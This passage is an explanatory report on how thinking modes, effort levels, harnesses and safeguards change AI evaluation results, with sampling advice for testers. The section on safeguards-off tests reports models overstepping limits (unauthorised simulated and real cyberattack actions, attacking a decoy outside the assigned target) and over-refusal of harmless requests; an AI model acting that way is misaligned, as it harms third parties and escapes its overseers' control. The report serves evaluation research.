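| Qwen3-32B | 126 | 123 |

The largest change is 3 requests, or 1.5 percentage points, but the study is too small to exclude a moderate effect. For Qwen3-32B, the usual 95% interval runs from about 11 points fewer refusals with thinking to 8 points more. Pairing the answers by request would probably narrow this interval, but the totals don't show how many individual requests changed label.

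Qwen3-8B was in all three experiments, which makes the disagreement easier to examine:

| Study | Harmful requests | What the researchers measured | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | 2,500, mostly jailbreak prompts | Majority label of 32 answers | More compliance |
| Gao and colleagues | 1,128, from public collections | Risk, practicability and refusal phrases | Lower risk and more refusals in mid-sized models |
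| Li and colleagues | 200, from a refusal test and real chats | Whether the answer fulfilled the request | 1 point less non-compliance |

The studies probably disagree partly because they used different requests. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used test, and 91.2% of those in FORTRESS, a set of adversarial prompts written by experts. Ri and colleagues used the same graders for both, but left AdvBench out of their main comparison because the models already refused most of its requests, leaving little room for thinking to improve the result. A jailbreak prompt often gives a harmful task an innocent-sounding purpose. Extra reasoning could develop that purpose into a plan, but might only confirm the danger of a blunt request. None of the three studies tested this explanation by running both kinds of request in both modes with the same measure.

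The measures differ as well. In SafeRBench, with thinking on, 70% of Qwen3-8B's answers contained no standard refusal phrase, but their average risk was only about 10% of the maximum. Many of those answers must have avoided serious harm without an explicit refusal. Li and colleagues would count such an answer as non-compliance if it offered something safer instead of what the user wanted. More than half of Qwen3-8B's refusals in their study included a safer alternative. Thinking could therefore lower an answer's risk score without changing whether it fulfilled the request.

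That cannot be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues also found more explicit refusals with thinking on in mid-sized models. In the data from Li and colleagues, the share of Qwen3-8B's refusals that were explicit fell slightly, from 69% to 66%, so the results for this model still partly conflict. SafeRBench contains no harmless requests, so some of the extra safety it measured in mid-sized models may have come with the kind of over-refusal that Ri and colleagues observed in GPT-OSS-20B.

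Switching thinking on appears to make little difference to how often the larger commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, refuse direct requests. The evidence for these two models doesn't cover jailbreak prompts, where the smaller models' behaviour changed most, so the finding can't be extended to them.

### A change in the style of refusing

A mode can change what a model's refusals say without changing how often it refuses. Li and colleagues sorted the refusals by the reason given. With thinking on, the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, while the share that appealed to ethics or harm rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. The model also suggested a morally better course of action in 61% of refusals, up from 48%.

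GPT-5.3 moved the other way. Its refusals without a reason rose from 16 of 175 to 26 of 177, and it appealed to ethics less often. Thinking evidently does not give models a common style of refusal.

Even the change in Qwen3-32B may be partly noise. Two models that were equally likely to refuse without giving a reason would show a gap this large about 3% of the time, but the researchers compared many features across four pairs of settings, so we should expect a few such gaps by chance. Their labels for moral suggestions were also among the least reliable, with a kappa of only 0.41 between two grading models.

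The frequency of the stylistic features differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points between thinking on and off, which is no more than the difference between two sets of answers collected in the same mode. When Li and colleagues collected new answers to 138 of the same requests from 13 of the models, the frequency changed by an average of 3.0 points, although the smaller number of requests makes this repeat somewhat noisier.

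### Two p-values from one medical exam

Diyasena and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking on 193 multiple-choice questions from an official sample paper for the first part of the MRCP, an exam that British doctors take to enter specialties in internal medicine. They submitted every question to each model three times. Instant answered 549 of 579 correctly (94.8%) and Thinking 563 (97.2%).

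For their main analysis, they counted a question as correct in a mode if at least two of its three answers were correct:

| | Thinking correct | Thinking wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instant correct | 183 | 1 |
| Instant wrong | 6 | 3 |

McNemar's test uses only the seven questions on which the modes differ. If neither mode were better, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1, in either direction, is

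p = 2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 16/128 = 0.125

which is not significant by the usual standard of 0.05. With seven questions, only a 7–0 split would have been significant (p = 0.016).

A second analysis used all 1,158 answers. The odds of a correct answer were 563 to 16 for Thinking and 549 to 30 for Instant, an odds ratio of 1.92. The researchers tested this difference with generalised estimating equations, which allow for the tendency of answers to the same question to be right or wrong together, and found p = 0.014.

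The majority vote discards information that the second analysis keeps. If Instant answers a question correctly twice and Thinking does so three times, both have a correct majority, so the first test counts them as equal. Instant had a wrong majority on 9 questions, which account for at most 27 of its 30 wrong answers, and Thinking had a wrong majority on 4, which account for at most 12 of its 16. At least 3 of Instant's errors and 4 of Thinking's therefore had no effect on the first test. The vote also gives a question the same weight whether Thinking beat Instant by three correct answers to none or by two to one.

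The first analysis tests whether a vote among three answers would be right more often in one mode, and the second tests whether a single answer is more likely to be right. The second matters more to a student who asks once. But Diyasena and colleagues made the first, question-level comparison their primary analysis, and quoting only the second's p-value of 0.014 would hide the weaker primary result. The 0.014 also rests on just 46 wrong answers, many of them to the same questions, and the correction for repeated answers can understate the uncertainty when the errors come from so few questions.

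On average, Instant made 10 errors per attempt at the exam and Thinking made about 5. Both modes scored so high that thinking had little room to improve the result, and most of the questions tested recall. A harder exam that required more steps of reasoning might produce a larger gap.

The two modes also seemed to make different kinds of error. Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced each answer, found that most of Instant's errors came from misreading the question or choosing an overly familiar diagnosis. Thinking's errors were more varied, and a larger share involved faulty logic. There were only 30 errors in one mode and 16 in the other, so this is just a hint about where a student should look for mistakes.

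### A large gain from thinking, and none from more effort

A simulated laboratory task left more room for improvement. Barazandeh and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 measurements of a sample and asked it to accept the sample, reject it or continue working on it. Because they had fully specified the simulation, they could calculate the best choice in every case. Apart from tiny deductions for time, accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point and rejecting earned nothing. They scored the model by its regret, the average number of points it lost compared with the best choice.

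In 1,200 cases without time pressure, average regret was 0.268 with thinking off and 0.057 with thinking on at low effort. The reduction of 0.210 has a 98.75% interval from 0.180 to 0.242, so a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance.

Much of the gain came from reducing one kind of mistake, in which the model asked to continue when it should have accepted. In all these cases, too little time remained to do any more work on the sample. The prompt did not state this, so the model had to work it out from the durations and the cutoff. Regret from this mistake fell from 0.189 with thinking off to 0.043 with thinking on. The remaining regret fell by a similar proportion, from 0.079 to 0.014, so thinking appears to have improved the judgement of samples as well as the arithmetic about time.

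The researchers detected no further improvement when they raised the effort to medium or high. Their intervals extend to about 0.02 on either side of zero, which they note is less than a tenth of the gain from switching thinking on. But 0.02 is also about a third of the regret that remained at low effort, so a useful improvement is still possible. They collected the medium-effort answers about 13 hours after the low-effort ones, and a change at Anthropic in between could have affected that comparison.

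Higher effort was slower and more expensive. At low effort, 99% of answers arrived within 8.6 seconds, compared with 14.2 seconds at high effort. A thousand decisions cost about $0.31 with thinking off, $0.55 at low effort and $0.75 at high.

Thinking made less difference to Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose regret was 0.062 in its fast mode and 0.047 with thinking. This difference did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Sonnet's fast mode did about as well as Haiku's thinking mode, although the two models judged different cases. Thinking seems to help less when a model already does well without it, which would also fit the small gain in the medical exam.

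### Better answers that arrive too late

Laboratory processes often have deadlines. In a second set of experiments, Barazandeh and colleagues allowed only two decisions, accept or reject, and the system rejected the sample if no answer arrived in time. An answer was therefore useful only if it arrived in time and was better than rejecting the sample.

It may seem sufficient to multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. This is wrong if the late answers differ from the rest. Let t be the share on time, a the average gain of the answers that arrive on time and b the average gain of the late ones. If all answers are valid, the multiplication gives

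t × [ta + (1 − t)b]

but the process receives only ta. The first figure is too high by t(1 − t)(b − a). In the researchers' example, half the answers are on time, and the gains are 0.05 for those and 0.35 for the late ones. The multiplication predicts a gain of 0.10, while the actual gain is 0.025.

Haiku was slowest where its reasoning was most valuable. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, thinking answers that arrived late would have gained an average of 0.25 over rejection, compared with 0.05 for those that arrived on time. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens would have gained 0.53, but all of them were late. As a result, thinking delivered less than half as much value as the fast mode.

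A repeat with 300 new cases confirmed that the multiplication overestimates the benefit of thinking, but the two modes did not rank the same way again, so it is too early to conclude that the fast mode is better at this deadline. The 2.1-second deadline is also severe. The kind of answer that missed it had enough time when the limit was 60 seconds.

Requests from other users can slow answers, as higher effort does. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The processor generated three times as many tokens per second in total, but each answer took longer. The share of thinking answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Thinking mode could therefore appear useful in a test on a quiet server but hardly benefit customers on a busy one.

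### Collisions while a robot thinks

Delay does more harm when the surroundings keep changing. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models guide a simulated robot through city streets with pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles. At each step, the model received images and chose an action such as moving two metres forward, turning or waiting. In the real-time condition, the simulation kept running while the model generated its answer.

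The researchers ran the same 36 routes at three levels of crowding. At the most crowded level, with the developers' default effort, the models reached the destination in 94.1% of attempts and averaged 40.7 collisions per attempt. That figure counts every contact, so a robot standing in a crowd can collect many. When the researchers paused the city during thinking, the average was 3.3. Their instructions to the models also differed between these conditions, but most of the gap comes from collisions that happened while the robot waited for an answer, which accounted for 34.3 of the 40.7.

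Xu and colleagues then raised the effort. These are averages over the eight models, again at the most crowded level:

| | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Collisions per attempt while acting | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Collisions per attempt while thinking | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| All collisions per attempt | 40.7 | 62.0 |

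The percentages in the first two rows changed very little. Each column covers 288 attempts, so 0.7% is two attempts, and the higher arrival rate also reflects two more arrivals. The collision counts are more informative and show that the actions became slightly safer, but the longer waits caused far more collisions than the better actions prevented.

Raising effort can increase response time much more than it improves performance, as it did for Anthropic's Fable model. Between medium and higher effort, Fable's progress towards the destination rose by 11%, from 1.69 to 1.88 metres per decision, while its average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. Over a route of the same length, it would have needed about 10% fewer decisions but spent about eight times as long thinking in total. At default effort, response time multiplied by the number of decisions explained 93% of the variation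 in collisions across the eight models, although eight is a small sample for such an estimate.

Raising effort from medium to a higher level worsened a combined safety score for all eight models. Comparing higher effort with the default may give a different result, because each developer chooses its own default. If a model's default is low effort and it is safest at medium, high effort could score better than the default but worse than medium.

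These results apply to robots that stand still while they wait for a remote model. A robot with a fast local controller could step out of the way while a slower model planned the route. In a chat about tax law, a 50-second delay is only annoying. If the test had ignored the time the model took to respond, as most tests of language models do, it would have missed most of the collisions.

### Why "high" is not a unit

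Each developer defines its own effort settings, so the same label can mean different amounts of reasoning. Xu and colleagues had to choose three levels separately for each model, so "higher" in their table stands for eight different settings. Suppose one company's model generates an average of 6,000 thinking tokens at high, while another's generates 8,000 at medium and 30,000 at high. With both set to high, the second model would generate five times as many thinking tokens as the first. Its medium setting would be a closer match to the first model's high.

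The same effort label can even describe two settings of one model. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 had a regret of 0.268 with thinking off and 0.057 with thinking on, so a table that listed only "Haiku 5.5, low" could contain either figure. Sonnet 5.5 does not allow users to switch thinking off. To give it a fast mode similar in purpose to Haiku's, Barazandeh and colleagues had to combine low effort with Anthropic's most restrictive setting, which permits no thinking before the answer.

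Percentages do not provide a common unit either. Ri and colleagues stopped the reasoning at 50% or less of the length the model had reached naturally, so half of one model's reasoning may be longer than all of another's.

Token counts, response times and costs are easier to compare across models than names such as "high", and each suits a different purpose. A company with a fixed budget could compare models at equal cost, even if one runs at low effort and the other at high. For the robot in the street, equal response time would be fairer. Equal token counts would suit neither case well, because models differ in price and speed. If a score is published with only the word "high", readers can't tell how much reasoning the model needed to achieve it.

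## One model under different harnesses and safeguards

A harness is the software around a model in a test or a product. It controls which tools the model can use, how often it can retry and how much of its earlier work it can still see. Users can often choose an effort level, but they rarely learn anything about the harness. In September 2026, changing the harness moved one model's score on the same test by up to 80 percentage points.

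### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, infer the goal and reach it in few actions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. For example, if Sol worked out on move 12 that a switch opened a door but left this out of its notes, it had to work it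 out again on move 13. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
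|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two published scores differ in effort as well as harness, because Astra did best at maximum effort with one harness and at high effort with the other. At equal effort, the gap is at least 35.9 points. The endorsement gap between Microsoft's Creative and Balanced styles was 18 points, although that study measured something quite different.

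Effort seemed to matter a lot in the Standard harness, where scores ranged over 45 points, but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where they ranged over 3. The difference is partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The low score at low effort is odd because Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning, and ARC Prize gives neither an explanation nor a margin of error. Customers cannot choose the no-reasoning setting, and OpenAI had no plans to offer it, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

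The Provider Adapter scored higher at a lower cost. Its best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

### Which score is like for like

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison between companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface and has to choose what to write down. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. Both scores are correct for the different configurations of Astra they measure.

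Many readers saw a comparison that mixed the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which the news site had also published. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Of the 92.1-point gap, 54.9 points separate the two models in the Standard harness. The other 37.2 come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter and lowering its effort from maximum to high. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses, so readers need to check the label before comparing two rows.

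OpenAI recommends comparing models with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, as they are in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so testing every model in the Standard harness may handicap OpenAI's models more than a model trained to keep notes. But if each company uses its own harness, a gap between two scores also reflects the companies' engineering. That kind of comparison suits customers choosing a finished product, but not researchers who want to compare the models themselves.

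No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. In OpenAI's July experiment, retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. Astra's best score on the semi-private games was only 1.6 times as high in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI did not report the separate effects of retained reasoning and compaction.

The harness also matters when comparing models with people. ARC Prize reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The summary at the top of the page omits the harness and effort setting. The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

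Developers make a similar choice when they connect an app to the model. OpenAI's newer Responses interface can keep Sol's reasoning across turns if the developer supplies the previous response's ID. Two apps that display the same model name might therefore perform very differently. Safeguards can also depend on the interface. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions in the Responses interface, but not in the older Chat Completions interface, which does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time.

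### The same model with different safeguards

OpenAI says it protects against cyber abuse with several layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check conversations, and later detection and disruption of abuse. A company can change the layers outside the model for some customers without changing the model.

Anthropic sells such versions under separate names. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is generally available and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos is available only through trusted access programmes, with safeguards designed to support work in those fields. A difference between their refusal rates would therefore measure the effect of the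 safeguards, not of two different models.

Safeguards can also distort a test of ability. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5, its safeguards handed some high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. Suppose the underlying model can solve 80% of a set of cybersecurity questions, Opus 4.8 can solve 40%, and the safeguards hand over 70% of the questions regardless of difficulty. Fable 5 would then score

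0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%

which understates the underlying model's ability by 28 points.

OpenAI has published results for two models, Astra and Sol, under standard access and under Daybreak Blue, a programme that relaxes some cyber safeguards for approved defenders. On tasks that involve proving that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, while Sol completed 5% and 90%. The level of access changed each model's result by at least 85 percentage points, but the choice of model changed it by less than 3 at either level. Comparing Sol under Daybreak Blue with Astra under standard access would wrongly suggest that Astra, the newer model, was far less capable.

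Some limits remained with Daybreak Blue access, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI can also make the model more cautious for accounts it considers higher risk, so two people using Astra may get different answers to the same question.

### Tests with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised cyberattack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI's summary of the test in its system card does not mention the classifiers, but it shows that the instructions affected Astra's behaviour. Astra acted outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention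 internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

This is evidence of a tendency in the model itself, which OpenAI's other safeguards would have to contain. It cannot show how often the public product behaves this way, because that product has the classifiers and a monitor that can pause a conversation. It also does not show that the classifiers would have stopped these actions, because they are meant to prevent misuse by users. Astra's reasoning often mentioned the possibility that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

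Models have taken such actions outside simulations too. In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The incident makes simulated results harder to dismiss, but it does not show how often public products take such actions either.

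### What each kind of test can support

Let h be the share of harmful requests that the model would fulfil without outer safeguards, and c the share of those harmful answers that the safeguards stop. The rate in the released product is

h(1 − c)

A test with safeguards off measures h. If the safeguards only block answers, the product's rate on the same requests with the same harness cannot exceed h. A low h supports the claim that the model resists those requests even if its classifiers fail. The released product could still be safe with a high h if c is close to 1.

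OpenAI tested Astra without production safeguards on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, so h was 8.5%. If the classifiers stopped 90% of the remaining answers, the product's rate would be 0.85%. But testers have to measure c on the answers the model gives when it fails to refuse, since a prompt that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the classifiers. If the classifiers caught only half of those answers, the rate would be 4.25%. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that both are less likely to fail on the same prompt.

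A test with safeguards off gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI notes that better prompts, longer runs or different supporting software could reveal more than its tests found. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a tester using only the Standard harness at low effort would have measured 17.5% and missed a configuration of the same model that scored 98.0%. A test of dangerous abilities therefore needs a strong harness as well as disabled classifiers.

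Switching off the classifiers also leaves the model's trained refusals in place. On a 60-question test of practical biology knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. Excluding all 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86.4%, which is also above the threshold.

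For some tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which helps with requests that the ordinary version would refuse. Testers then don't have to guess whether the model could have done a task it refused, but the two versions may differ in ability. On one protein test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40.

Testing a product as released can provide evidence of how its safeguards work in practice, including how often they refuse harmless requests. SecureBio found that a safeguarded configuration of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. For Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Astra refused more harmful requests than Sol but also more harmless ones, and a test without the outer safeguards could miss those additional refusals. These results do not show that Astra lacks dangerous knowledge, because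 a customer with a different level of access may be able to obtain it.

To estimate how a public product behaves for ordinary users, a test must include the product's actual safeguards and use a representative sample of what people ask. OpenAI built its main safety tests around difficult conversations from real use, and it warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

### What OpenAI discloses about its settings

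The text and tables of Astra's system card give these details for five safety tests:

| Test | Thinking effort | System prompt or instructions | Number of runs | Safeguards | Results split by setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but 95% intervals given | Off | No |
| Respecting warnings during a task | Maximum | Not stated | Not stated | Off | Not in the text |
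| False claims about coding work | Maximum | Standard developer prompt removed | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the text |
| Workplace tasks with a risk of harmful actions | Not stated | With and without a policy on asking for approval | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, by policy |
| AISI's simulated security tasks | Not stated | With and without an explicit limit on internet access | 500 and 499 | Not stated | Yes, by instruction |

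None of these entries gives enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test. Readers can sometimes work out a missing detail such as the sample size from the reported results, but not the effort level or system prompt. For example, GPT-5.5 Thinking had a refusal rate of 57.0% on the cyber jailbreaks, with an interval from 51.9% to 62.1%, which implies about 360 independent answers.

The workplace tasks show why it helps to report results with and without the approval policy separately. Without the policy, Sol caused harmful outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, a difference of 15.4 points. With the policy, which is the default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a difference of 5 points. Publishing only the results without the policy would have exaggerated how much safer the new model was for users on the default setting.

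Another test checked whether a model facing a very hard security problem would attack a decoy outside its assigned target. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without production safeguards. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum effort for what appears to be the same test, and 59.6% for a slightly updated version. The launch page gives no effort level beside its figure, so a difference in effort may explain why that figure is lower.

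Astra's rate was zero in all three reports, but the card's text omits the number of runs, so readers cannot tell how high the true rate might be.

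## How to sample across modes

A test that covers several modes produces several rates, so the tester has to decide in advance which number the decision at hand requires. The supplement study of Microsoft's three styles shows how much the choice matters. Liu and colleagues found that the chatbot called a supplement effective in 53 of 180 answers in Creative, 86 in Balanced (the default) and 81 in Precise. At least four summaries of these counts are reasonable:

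| Quantity | Supplement study | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Default-mode rate | 47.8% | Whether to warn people who never change the settings |
| Usage-weighted rate | About 44.6% | How much effort to spend on reducing such claims across all users |
| Worst-mode rate | 47.8% | Whether the product is acceptable in every mode a user can choose |
| Spread (highest rate minus lowest) | 18.3 points | Whether a test in one mode can stand for the others |

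The usage-weighted rate is the sum over modes of share × rate. Using the upper end of the estimate that Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin gave, as Search Engine Roundtable reported it, the shares are 70% for Balanced and 15% each for Creative and Precise:

0.70 × 47.8% + 0.15 × 29.4% + 0.15 × 45.0% = 44.6%

These weights are approximate. Parakhin gave them in November 2023, at least two months after the researchers collected the answers, and they cover all use of the chatbot, not only health questions. Here the error hardly matters, because shares of 60%, 20% and 20% would give 43.6%. It would matter more if a rarely used mode had a very high rate. A mode with a 90% rate adds 1.8 points to the total if its share is 2%, but 9 points if its share is 10%.

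A simple average of the three styles gives 40.7%, which is the expected rate for a user who picks a style at random. That number is useful for few decisions, and it is easy to distort. If Microsoft had added a fourth style that never endorsed a supplement, the simple average would have dropped to 30.6% even if nobody used that style.

The default was also the worst mode in this study, but it is not always. In the personality experiment by Park and colleagues, at least one personality had a higher rate than the default in 18 of 21 combinations. The spread between modes has a different weakness, because it does not measure how high the rates are. A product that made false claims 90% of the time in every mode would have a spread of zero.

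A tester can run all the modes when there are only three styles, but the number of possible system prompts is unlimited, so any set tested is a sample. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore treats test items and prompt wordings as random samples from a larger population, but temperature and model as deliberate choices. The highest rate among five sampled system prompts will usually be lower than the highest among fifty, so a "worst-mode rate" for system prompts should be reported with the number tested.

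Harnesses raise the same problem as modes. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computing tasks, by 17 models in six harnesses. The published intervals accounted only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

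### From a list of settings to a set of answers

The evaluator first lists the settings that the relevant users can change. For a public chatbot, these might include the model, the level of effort, web search, memory and the user's standing instructions. Developers can often change the system prompt and sometimes the temperature. A setting that no customer can choose, such as GPT-6 Astra with no reasoning, does not belong in a usage-weighted rate.

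The next step is a small screening run. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies including the UK's and Singapore's, advises evaluators to start with small runs to check that the test works. The guidance mainly covers tests of ability and excludes refusal tests, but most of its steps apply to refusal tests too. To screen modes, a tester could run about 40 items that the default mode sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, since items it always refuses or always answers rarely reveal a difference between modes.

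A screen of this size can detect only large effects. If two modes truly differ by 18 points and disagree on 30% of the items, the standard error of the difference on 40 items is about 8 points, and the test will detect the gap only about half the time. The tester should therefore keep the default, the most popular modes and any mode a hostile user would be likely to choose, even if the screen shows nothing unusual about them.

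Every retained mode then gets the same items, grader and grading rules. NAAIMES requires identical grading in every comparison but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Each item also needs repeated runs. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when combining temperatures, although the best number also depends on the cost of new items.

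Runs should be done in random order and over a short period. Diyasena and colleagues submitted their medical questions in the order of the printed exam paper and collected answers over almost seven weeks. If OpenAI had updated the service during that time, the update could have affected one mode more than the other. Shuffling modes and items together spreads the effect of a general update evenly across the modes.

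Shuffling does not help when a company updates only one mode, as Microsoft did with Precise in 2023, so the tester also needs a dated log. NAAIMES recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider, the test code version and all settings. If an app hides the model version, the tester can repeat a few items every day and look for a sudden change.

Testers should keep some items unused until the end. NAAIMES suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the set for adjusting the test and 20–30% for the final measurement, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. A survey of modes needs few items for screening and many for comparison. From a set of 340, a tester might use 40 for screening and 200 for the main comparison, then use the remaining 100 to confirm its findings.

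### More items or more runs

A tester who can afford 1,000 answers per mode could run 1,000 items once or 200 items five times. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, set out the standard formula for this choice. For J items with K runs each, the variance of a mode's measured rate is

(variance between items + mean within-item variance / K) / J

The variance between items measures how much their true probabilities differ. The variance within an item with probability p is p(1 − p), and measures how much its label changes from run to run. More runs per item reduce only the within-item part of the estimate's variance, while more items reduce both parts.

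Take a test of 200 harmful requests. The model complies half the time with 20% of them and never with the rest, so its compliance rate is 10%. The within-item variance averages 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The variance between items is the mean of the squared probabilities minus the square of their mean, which is 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.1² = 0.04. With one run per item, the standard error is √(0.09 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. Other designs compare as follows:

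| Items | Runs per item | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

Doubling the number of items gives the same precision as running each original item ten times, and requires a fifth as many answers. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error for 200 items would not fall below 1.4 points.

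Repeated runs helped even less in a real programming test. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 problems, five times each with two different prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition could have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 33% in the refusal example. They mostly used a temperature of 0.3, and they warn that repeats would be more useful at higher temperatures or with more problems of middling difficulty.

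Two or three runs are still worthwhile in a pilot, because a single run per item cannot show how much of the variance lies within items. New items can also be expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs as

K = √[(within-item variance × cost of an item) / (variance between items × cost of a run)]

In the refusal example, if preparing an item costs as much as 20 answers, the best number of runs per item in a single mode is K = √(1.25 × 20) = 5. Running each item in three modes divides the preparation cost among them, so the best number of runs per mode falls to about 3.

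The number of runs can also differ between items. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between covering tasks and repeating selected ones. On a programming test with 1,100 answers per configuration, their method produced narrower intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%.

All this assumes that the tester wants to generalise to new requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary by the US standards institute NIST of its own report, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a company only wants to know whether an update changed the model's answers to 200 particular requests, the variance between items no longer adds to the standard error. With five runs per request, the standard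 error in the refusal example falls from 1.6 points to 0.7.

Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which is too small for new requests and too large for the original 200. In the programming test, Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake made intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

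Similar questions can cause the same overconfidence. The supplement study had six questions about each of 30 supplements. If labels for the same supplement had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 times as large as for unrelated questions, and the 180 questions would provide as much information as 90 unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a single statistical model of all the systems under test, with a term for each group of related questions. This approach would also suit several modes.

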